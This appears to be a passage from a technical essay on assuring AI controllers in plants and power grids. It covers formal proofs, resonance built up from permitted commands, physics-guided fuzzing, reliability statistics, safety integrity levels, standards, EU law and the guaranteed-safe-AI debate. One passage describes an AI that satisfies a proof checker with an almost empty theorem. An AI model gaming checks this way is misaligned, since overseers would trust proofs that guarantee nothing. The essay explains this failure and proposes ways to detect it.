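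Assertions are the most useful part for plant control. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and that must be true whenever the program reaches it. If the filter's code asserts that the inflow it sends never exceeds the permitted inflow, then proving that no assertion fails also proves that the code applies the rule.

If proofs took less work, engineers might use them more often. A utility that replaces the tank's valve and updates the filter could prove the new version before installing it, instead of relying on an old proof of slightly different code. Engineers can also find faults while writing a formal model, before anyone completes a proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formally model a software package and obtained 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts.

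### When the specification or the model is wrong

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, argue that the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. A proof checker can't help much with these, because it only tests whether the conclusion follows from them.

An AI that writes both the theorem and its proof can satisfy the checker with a theorem that is almost empty. For example, it could prove that the tank never overflows by assuming that the outflow is always at least as large as the inflow. The checker would accept this proof, but the same proof would work for a controller that never closes the valve.

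*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes an automatic test for some of these cases. After the checker accepts a program, the test looks for at least one guarantee that refers to a condition in a separate specification. This catches proofs unconnected to the requirements, but not conditions that are true of everything or that misstate what people wanted. A simple extra precaution is to replace the controller with a deliberately bad one and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the theorem doesn't depend on the controller.

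A specification can also be meaningful but set the wrong limit. At the Louisville plant, a proof that the PLC would always shut off the steam at its programmed temperature would not have prevented the explosion, because the mixture could start heating itself well below that temperature. Spain's 435 kV ceiling would have been an equally poor limit to prove, because generators were allowed to disconnect at almost the same voltage.

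Errors in the model are harder to notice because the specification looks right. The tank's filter may have proofs of both its rule and its code, each based on the assumption that the valve closes in 60 seconds. If deposits slow the valve, the tank can overflow even though the software behaves exactly as proved.

One remedy is to prove the result for a range of models. If the valve may take anything up to 90 seconds, the invariant region becomes

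$$L + 0.9\,q^2 \le 5,$$

and the highest safe level at full inflow drops from 4.85 to 4.775 metres. The town gives up 7.5 cubic metres of storage in exchange for a proof that survives a stiff valve. Engineers can choose the range by comparing the model with measurements, as Castellanos and colleagues did with records from SWaT. But ordinary records contain few emergencies, so the model may be least accurate in the conditions that the proof is meant for.

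The plant can also check the proof's assumptions during operation. The filter could time each valve closure and raise an alarm if one takes more than 90 seconds. The original proof would then no longer apply, so the filter would have to use a lower limit based on the measured time until someone repairs the valve.

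## Testing for harm built up from permitted commands

Commands that are each within limits can still cause harm together. Reachability analysis can sometimes prove that no series of commands is harmful, but such proofs cover only small models and short periods, so engineers also need tests. Testing commands one at a time won't reveal this kind of harm, because each command will pass.

### How small commands add up

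Consider a crane that carries a load on a 9-metre cable. The load swings like a pendulum, and a full swing there and back takes 6 seconds. A safety filter keeps the crane's trolley within 0.1 metres of a mark on the rail, and a walkway begins 1 metre from the mark. If $x$ is the load's position and $u$ the trolley's, then apart from friction

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = \omega^2 (u - x),$$

where $\omega$ is $2\pi/6$, or about 1.05 per second. The load always accelerates towards the point below the trolley. Suppose that friction takes 15% off each swing from one side to the other.

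If the trolley moves from one end of its range to the other once a minute, the load almost comes to rest in between and stays within about 0.27 metres of the mark. If the trolley moves every 3 seconds, just as the load reaches the end of its swing, each move adds to the last:

| Swing | Furthest distance from the mark (m) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 1.03 |
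| Eventually | 1.23 |

After 33 seconds the load is over the walkway, although the trolley has never left its permitted range. The cause is resonance, which depends on the timing of the commands as much as on their size.

A tighter command limit helps only if the engineer knows how much the system amplifies the trolley's movement. Here the load eventually swings 12.3 times as far as the trolley moves from the mark, so halving the trolley's range keeps the load within 0.62 metres. But if friction takes only 5% off each swing, the factor rises to 39, and the load swings 1.95 metres even with the tighter limit. A bound on the load's position and speed works in both cases. Before each move, the filter calculates how far the load would swing if the trolley stayed still afterwards, and blocks the move if that distance is more than 1 metre.

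The effects of permitted commands can also build up without any swinging. Letting in one litre a second more than customers use breaks no flow limit, but it raises the level in the town's tank by 0.86 metres a day.

A lower-level controller can add to the effect. Many controllers keep a running total of past error, so a small, persistent error eventually produces a strong response. Suppose an AI requests 82 °C, a permitted setpoint, from a heater that can reach only 80 °C. After ten minutes at 80 °C, the total is 20 degree-minutes. If the AI then lowers the setpoint to 78 °C, the controller may leave the heater fully on for up to ten more minutes while the total falls back to zero. A well-designed controller stops adding to the total once the heater is at its maximum, but the AI's designer may not know whether a particular controller does this.

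Controllers that share a process can also overcorrect together. One pump acting alone might correct a 2 psi drop in pressure exactly. If three such pumps each correct the whole drop, the pressure ends up 4 psi too high, and their next correction leaves it 8 psi too low.

### Two cases from power systems

On 11 January 2019, a failed connection gave the controls of a steam turbine in Florida a wrong voltage reading. According to Zhu (2022), the controls then closed and reopened the turbine's valves about every four seconds. The grid of eastern North America has a natural swing with the same period. Fritch (2019), in *EI Oscillation Event*, put the resulting power swings at 200 MW around Florida and 50 MW around New England, at the other end of the coast. They lasted around 18 minutes, until the plant operator took the turbine out of service by hand, according to NERC's *January 11, 2019 Eastern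 Interconnection Forced Oscillation Event*. That is about 265 swings. NERC's *Oscillation Analysis Webinar* (2019) describes a similar 45-minute event at a large plant in the Louisiana area and calls such interactions "not a rare occurrence".

Damage can also build up over months. At the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Siberia, an automatic system varied the output of Unit 2 to balance the grid during the night of 16 August 2009. The turbine vibrated heavily in the middle of its power range, a zone that the operating rules classed as "not recommended" but did not forbid. The unit crossed this zone four times in one hour, according to Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022). POWER Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster* reports that at 08:13 the control system had set the output inside the zone, and the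 staff did not object. The bolts holding down the turbine cover failed, water flooded the hall, and 75 people died.

Of the 80 bolts, 41 had fatigue fractures. Fatigue cracks grow a little with each cycle of stress, so the damage depends on the machine's whole history. The life of a steel part is commonly inversely proportional to roughly the cube of the stress. Vibration had risen fourfold since April, and if the stress in the bolts rose in proportion, each hour used up as much of their life as 64 hours had before.

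A bound on the power setpoint can't capture this cumulative harm. That takes a limit on vibration or on the number of crossings. The unit had a vibration limit of 160 micrometres, but its vibration reached 840. Engineering New Zealand reports that operators had turned off the alarms, while POWER Magazine reports that staff were not allowed to rely on the new monitoring system because nobody had formally accepted it.

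Fatigue may not be the whole explanation. IAHR (2020), a later review by an association of hydraulic engineers, calls the official conclusion tentative and notes that it does not explain why other units also failed. A pressure surge in the water or an electrical short circuit may have triggered the final break.

### Searching for harmful sequences

A setpoint with ten permitted values that changes 20 times has $10^{20}$ possible histories, so engineers need a way to choose which to test. Software testers often use fuzzing, in which a tool generates inputs automatically. The usual tools favour inputs that run code no earlier test has reached. This measure, called code coverage, is a poor guide to a physical process. On the crane, moving the trolley once in each direction might run every line of the program. The tool would then have no reason to favour longer sequences, even though the load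 swung further with each move.

Georgia Tech's *ICSFlux* describes a fuzzing tool that is guided by physics instead. It treats the controller as a sealed box, sends only commands that an operator may normally send, and steers the search by how close the process comes to an unsafe limit. For the crane, such a score could be the smallest distance left between the load and the walkway:

$$\rho = \min_t \left(1 - |x(t)|\right).$$

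The score is the distance left before the load reaches the limit, which is 0.81 metres after one swing and 0.66 after two. A score below zero means the load has crossed the limit. A search can keep the command sequences with the lowest scores, vary them and try again.

The researchers used ICSFlux on 11 PLCs in six sectors, including water treatment, power grids and chemical manufacturing, and found 20 safety violations. In a simulated chemical plant, valid operator commands pushed a stable reactor past its pressure limit until it exploded. The method also cut the search space by about half, but half of $10^{20}$ histories is still far too many to try, so most of the benefit probably comes from searching in the right direction.

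Even after the researchers tightened the safety margins, the controller's reaction to a steady stream of small, approved adjustments could still make the pressure overshoot and the reactor fail. The crane with little friction behaves the same way. Georgia Tech presents this as a threat from attackers, but an AI that constantly makes small adjustments to save energy could produce a harmful pattern by accident.

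A search can miss a hazard if its score leaves out part of the state. For example, a score based on temperature alone would steer the search away from a cold reactor full of unreacted ingredient. A score based only on distance from the walkway would rate the crane's load safest as it passes the mark, which is where it moves fastest. *ConTest* (2025) guides its search with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that engineers also use in stability proofs. For the crane, such a function would count speed as well as position.

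The number of violations can also mislead, because a search may find the same fault many times in slightly different forms. *Finding Causally Different Tests for an Industrial Control System* (2023) found such repetition in a benchmark that experts, researchers and hackathon teams had built over several years for a real water-treatment system. Its search method groups tests by cause and looks for tests that fit no existing group.

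### From the simulator to the plant

Simulation is the right place to search for harmful command sequences, because the simulated plant can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. Whether the real plant could fail in the same ways depends on how accurate the model is. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber Physical System State Transitions* reports on a search that found several faults the developers of a small drone system had missed, and the researchers then checked the results on real aircraft. Engineers at a waterworks can't overfill a tank to check a simulation, but they can run the harmless first part of a sequence on the real plant and see whether the water level follows the prediction.

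The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real PLC runs its real program while a computer simulates the equipment. *SPHERE CPS Enclave* describes a shared facility that can work this way, with PLCs, operator screens and a water-treatment scenario into which researchers introduce faults. These tests can reveal delays, rounding errors and unexpected behaviour in the lower-level controller, such as the heater's running total. They run in real time, so a week of testing covers only 168 hours of operation. They won't reveal a stiff valve if the simulated valve moves freely.

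In shadow operation, the AI receives live readings and proposes commands, but human operators run the plant. This shows how the AI handles noisy or missing data and where it disagrees with the operators. It can't reveal resonance, because the AI's commands don't move anything. On the crane, the AI would receive readings of a load that a careful operator keeps steady, and each move it proposed would look harmless. Engineers should therefore run the proposed commands as a sequence in the simulator as well. Operators can also enter the AI's settings by hand, as they did at Yokkaichi, so that the plant responds to the AI's choices but a person can still refuse them.

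Under staged authority, engineers then give the AI real control within a narrow range, with an operator present, and widen the range when the AI meets criteria they wrote in advance. This lets them measure amplification while it is still harmless. If they keep the trolley within 2 centimetres of the mark and move it in time with the load, the load eventually swings 25 centimetres. With the same amplification, the load would swing 1.23 metres if the range were 10 centimetres, so they know not to widen it that far. This extrapolation works only where the response is proportional to the command, which is not true of a reactor whose heat output doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature.

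A small plant is also a safer place to start than a large one. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that engineers changed the power of a university reactor remotely and automatically for the first time in the United States.

### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

Even a thorough search doesn't reveal how often a plant will fail. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that one failure proves only that failure is possible, and that an estimated rate means little without its uncertainty. Three failures in 1,000 random tests give an estimated rate of 0.003. But a program with a true rate of 0.001 would fail at least three times in 1,000 tests about 8% of the time, so the result doesn't firmly rule out the lower rate.

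Dangerous failures have to be much rarer than that. Suppose a regulator requires fewer than one in ten million hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, the test must be long enough that a plant with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

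$$e^{-\lambda t} \le 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

| Claimed rate, below | Failure-free hours needed | One plant | 100 similar plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |

A single failure during the test raises the last requirement to about 47 million hours. A six-week trial (about 1,000 hours) without failures supports, at best, a claim of one failure in 330 hours.

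Simulation can supply the hours quickly. A thousand computers, each running the simulation 100 times faster than real time, would complete 30 million hours in under two weeks. But those hours are evidence about the model, and if the model leaves out a stiff valve, none of them will show its effects.

The last column of the table assumes that the plants are alike and fail independently. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assuming independence can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic. Suppose an AI mishandles a kind of drought that has a 5% chance of occurring in any year. If a hundred waterworks in one region use this AI for three years, there is an 86% chance that none of them experiences such a drought, and they could report 300 plant-years without a failure. The plants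 may also be less alike than they seem. Sahin (2025), in *Physics-Aware Cybersecurity for Industrial Control Systems*, argues that two plants with the same PLC software can fail in entirely different ways, because the software interacts with different physical processes.

Fault injection, in which testers cause faults on purpose, can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed for one kind of failure. Suppose a level sensor fails once in 10,000 hours, and the danger is that the AI mishandles the failure. To keep this below one dangerous failure in ten million hours, the AI may mishandle at most one sensor failure in 1,000. Showing that takes about 3,000 injected faults without a mistake, or 250 hours at five minutes each. The calculation requires testers to know how often sensors fail and to inject faults that resemble real ones. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly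 Correlated Tests* (2022), statistical testing requires each case to be as likely in the test as in real operation. A guided search doesn't meet this condition because it picks unusual cases on purpose. Fault injection also doesn't test for failures that need no fault, such as the crane's resonance.

Each change to the AI model limits how much operating evidence the operator can collect on a single version. If the supplier updates the model every month, no version runs for more than about 730 hours at one plant, and the best claim that record can support is one failure in 240 hours. If the controller keeps learning, the operator may never collect a useful record. To count the old version's hours towards the new one, the operator needs a reason to believe that the update made nothing worse, and a few repeated tests can't provide that for rare failures.

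Repairing a fault raises the same problem, because the repaired program is a new version with an unknown failure rate. Leaving the program unchanged doesn't fully restore confidence either. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates that confidence approaches certainty as failure-free runs accumulate, but levels off below certainty once testers have observed a failure.

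If the AI is replaced but its safety filter stays the same, only part of the filter's track record still applies, because the new AI may send combinations of commands that the old one never sent.

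## Deciding how much assurance is enough

Proofs, tests and trips each lower the chance of harm without removing it, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the evidence shows that the system stays within that limit. Process engineers start from the possible harm and work back to how reliable each safeguard has to be.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 is the version for process plants. *Process safety SIL based systems*, a guide from the industrial gas company BOC, divides a requirement into the safety function, which is what a safeguard does, and the safety integrity level (SIL), which is how reliably it does it. On the town's tank, the function is to close the second valve when water touches the high switch.

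| SIL | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-9}$ |

HSE sets the boundary between the two columns at one demand a year. It also counts everything the safety function needs, including utilities, as part of the safety system. If the tank's second valve needs compressed air to close, a compressor failure counts as a failure of the safety function.

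### From tolerable risk to a target

Suppose that the cooled reactor loses its cooling once in ten years. An operator who hears the alarm fails to restore it 1 time in 10, and half the time someone is close enough for a runaway to kill them. Without a trip, that would happen about once in 200 years. If the company tolerates one such death in 100,000 years, the trip's chance of failing when needed can be at most

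$$\frac{F_{\text{tolerable}}}{F_{\text{cause}} \times P_{\text{alarm fails}} \times P_{\text{someone there}}} = \frac{10^{-5}}{0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.002.$$

The trip has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, which falls in the SIL 2 range. Engineers can estimate the three numbers in the denominator from records, but the company and its regulator have to choose the numerator.

Each SIL covers a tenfold range of risk reduction, so the label alone isn't enough to establish that the remaining risk is tolerable. The SIL chart from PR electronics, which makes signal converters, uses a risk reduction factor of 200 as an example. That factor is also in SIL 2, but on this reactor it would leave two and a half times the tolerable risk.

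The figure also depends on maintenance. A valve that sticks at a random moment stays stuck, on average, for half the time between tests, so its chance of failing when needed is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is how often it sticks and $T$ is the time between tests. If it sticks once in 100 years and the plant tests it every year, the result is 0.005, which is too high here. Testing every four months gives 0.0017, which leaves very little for the sensor and the logic.

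### How an AI controller changes the target

An AI can raise the risk-reduction target without changing the safety system. Suppose an AI saves energy by running the reactor close to its limit, and the reactor starts to overheat once a year instead of once every ten years. The trip now has to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, which requires SIL 3. According to PR electronics, a SIL 3 function must also tolerate one hardware fault, so the plant would probably need a second shut-off valve.

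The supplier may reply that its AI is far more reliable than that. But under IEC 61511, according to the safety consultancy Kenexis, nobody may assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than $10^{-5}$ per hour, or about once in 11 years. A supplier who wants credit for a lower rate has to build the controller as a safety system. This seems reasonable, since demonstrating even $10^{-5}$ per hour would take 34 years of failure-free running at one plant.

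A safety filter in the ordinary control system also gets little credit for reducing risk. Kenexis puts the maximum at a factor of 10 and stresses independence, which a filter lacks if it shares a controller with the AI. A standby controller running the same program doesn't provide redundancy. The standard also limits how many times the control system can be counted in one accident scenario. If an AI in that system causes the overheating and the operator's alarm also runs on it, the filter gets no credit. A filter on separate hardware could bring the required factor back down from 5,000 to 500.

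A high SIL can't make up for a wrong bound, such as the nameplate temperature at Louisville.

### AI inside and outside the safety function

Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, the main international document on this question. It is a technical report, which describes methods but sets no requirements. It notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It then classifies each use by how close the AI is to the safety function:

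| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions inside the safety function | A neural network decides when the second valve closes |
| A2 | Works inside it without making its decisions | Software looks for faults in the high switch |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop it | A language model drafts the trip's program |
| C | Stays outside but can affect it indirectly | A controller keeps the tank nearly full, so the switch acts more often |
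| D | Stays outside, with enough separation to have no effect | A controller's setpoints pass through a fixed limit well below the switch |

A second scale classifies the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, such as a simple formula with understandable parameters. Class II covers AI that needs extra methods where those standards fall short. For Class III, according to the report, no adequate methods are known. Deep neural networks are likely to fall into Class II or III.

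The report therefore has no accepted route for Class III technology at levels A to C. At level D, the existing safety standards apply whatever the technology. The AI may keep learning during operation only at level D.

A conventional hardwired trip doesn't by itself put an AI at level D. The report's example of level C is an AI that changes how often the plant needs the safety system, as the energy-saving reactor controller does. For level D, the engineer also has to show that the AI can't wear out the trip, disable it or make the plant need it more often than assumed in the calculation.

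The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this description into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, justified the project by saying that existing standards do not cover AI comprehensively. Part 1 will cover both AI used inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard an AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, which lists it as a project. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A supplier that advertises compliance with TS 22440 should therefore have to say which draft it used.

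### What European law covers

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider's duties then include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. AI in machinery moves to the separate machinery regulation, with equivalent requirements due by the same day.

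The delay may last longer for some equipment. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design.

The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for efficiency, automation or convenience don't have one. But any component whose failure endangers people or property is a safety component too, so an AI that runs a town's pumps to save electricity could well qualify even though it has no safety function.

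The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* do not resolve this case, because none of those for water or energy is an AI that itself operates pumps, valves or generators. The Commission classes an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk, but not AI that forecasts electricity demand. It also excludes an AI that forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision because the link to harm is indirect, though it accepts that the AI's errors could affect grid stability.

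These examples rely on draft guidelines. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes them as a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once to count as high-risk. An AI can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules and still raise a plant's SIL target, so the legal category is a poor substitute for the engineering calculation.

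### Can a person approve each command?

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance that is more cautious. They advise operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems. Under the guidance, humans remain responsible for functional safety. The agencies also suggest logging the AI's actions under its own identity and writing contracts that let the operator turn AI features off.

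Whether a person can usefully approve commands depends on the time available. Using the earlier examples:

| Event | Time to act |
|---|---|
| A 40 GW grid loses a 1 GW power station | 6.4 seconds |
| Iberia, from the Granada disconnection to the Badajoz one | 19 seconds |
| The tank's inlet sticks fully open at 3.5 metres with no demand | About 4 minutes until the second valve must start closing |
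| A line goes from 60% to 120% of its rated current | About 9 minutes |
| The reactor loses its cooling at 80 °C | About 25 minutes |
| A wrong chlorine dose leaves the waterworks | 30 minutes until it reaches the first customer |

If an operator needs two minutes to notice a problem, understand it and respond, there is no time for approval in the first two cases and barely enough for the tank. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

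CISA's advice still makes sense on a grid if people apply it to slower decisions. An operator can approve how much reserve to hold for the next hour, while governors and relays handle the seconds after a fault. The advice restricts AI control but not conventional automation, which the Iberian investigators wanted more of. An AI that reacts to faults within seconds needs a bound and a fallback that work without anyone's approval. The people who chose the bound and tested the fallback are then responsible, not whoever is on shift.

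Even when operators have enough time to review each request, approval can become a formality. An AI that acts every five minutes makes 288 requests a day. If 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, operators see a dangerous one about every five weeks, among thousands of safe ones. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that human oversight can create new risks. Its example is a driver who doesn't know the road is icy and takes over from an autonomous car because it seems too cautious.

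CISA suggests returning to non-AI control when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds, but it gives no numbers for them. A controller can also perform well until the moment when the fallback can no longer recover the plant. The reactor therefore needs a temperature threshold as well, 87 °C in the earlier example, however good the AI's record is.

### The dispute over mathematical guarantees

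Some researchers consider thresholds and testing inadequate for critical infrastructure. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose an approach with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification in that model.

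*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) argues that testing AI for power grids covers only a tiny fraction of possible situations and can't provide a quantitative guarantee. It also argues that testing leads to patches that can cause new failures. For example, a rule against shutting down a power plant at peak demand could also block a necessary emergency shutdown. Dalrymple would have an AI prove that its actions keep every safety variable within bounds, and would install the AI only after a separate program had checked the proof.

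Critics doubt that such a proof establishes much about the physical world. Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that logic can establish facts about an algorithm but not about what a physical machine will do when running it. Dickson extends the criticism to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). The most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model, and nobody can measure their starting conditions completely. Unlike a mathematical proof, a proof about equipment also isn't portable, because someone has to inspect the equipment to know that the proof applies.

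Dalrymple partly agrees, accepting that the guarantee holds only while reality is consistent with the model. Operators would therefore have to monitor the model's assumptions continuously. Grids and tanks are easier to model than societies or living cells, because conservation laws describe much of their behaviour. Critics who rely on simulation instead of proof also need a model.

The objection about specifications is harder to answer, and Dalrymple's article happens to illustrate it. In the Iberian blackout, the voltage rose too high. The article, published five weeks later while the investigation was still under way, links the blackout to fluctuating renewable output and problems with grid synchronization. Its sample requirement is that voltage must never drop below a set level, so proving that a system met it would not have prevented the blackout. A maximum voltage is easy to add now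 only because the grid failed and people studied why.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because an engineer can put a failure rate on a proof. If harm is impossible while every assumption holds, then harm can occur no more often than the assumptions fail:

$$F_{\text{harm}} \le F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_n.$$

Suppose the proof for the tank depends on the valve, the level sensor and a maximum inflow. The valve becomes too slow once in 50 years, the sensor drifts out of tolerance once in 20, and the inflow exceeds the maximum once in 200. Together, these failures occur 0.075 times a year, or about once in 13 years. That is barely better than the 11 years that IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary control system. If monitoring catches nine out of ten of these failures in time, the rest occur about once in 130 years.

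The calculation leaves out assumptions that nobody wrote down. A tank has few of them, but a national grid has thousands of relays with unknown settings, and at least ten Spanish power plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. A proof is therefore strong evidence for a tank or a filter's code, but it can't yet replace separate protection for a whole grid.

### What changed in ARIA's programme

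Dalrymple's article describes Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan had a political aim as well as a technical one. ARIA hoped that demonstrating AI under mathematical guarantees would build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. AI has also progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Energy dispatch and water operations are listed as possible later applications, but the programme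 ends in late 2027.

The revision still has a role for proofs. One design that Ammann hopes to certify combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, much like the Simplex architecture. But she no longer expects a general rule requiring companies to use such designs, so a utility that wants this kind of design will have to ask for it.

Ammann also expects people's work to change as machines write and check more proofs. Trust will then depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. ARIA is funding tools that would help them find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The thesis also treats Dickson's point about portability as an open problem, since a regulator needs good reason to believe that a supplier's proof applies to the system actually installed. Another open question in the thesis is how the people affected can have a say in which risks a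 specification allows.

### A checklist for judging a claimed bound

Someone who has to approve a bound can put these questions to the supplier or the plant's own engineers.

| Question | An answer that should delay approval |
|---|---|
| Could the harm happen while every reading is in range? | "We used the existing alarm limits." |
| Where does the number come from? | The nameplate, or a level at which other equipment already trips |
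| Where does the sensor measure, and how long may the limit be exceeded? | One threshold, with no location or duration |
| Which valve speed, sensor error and largest disturbance does the calculation assume, and what checks them now? | "We measured them at installation." |
| What happens when no command satisfies every bound? | Penalty weights that only the programmer has seen |
| What else can the AI change? | The filter's limits, or a flow that the filter ignores |
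| What did the supplier prove or test, and on which version? | "Formally verified", without the theorem and its assumptions |
| What risk reduction does the plant need, and which equipment provides it? | A SIL label without a calculation, or a filter in the AI's own controller |
| If the AI fails, who or what acts, and how quickly? | An operator, when the physics allows six seconds |
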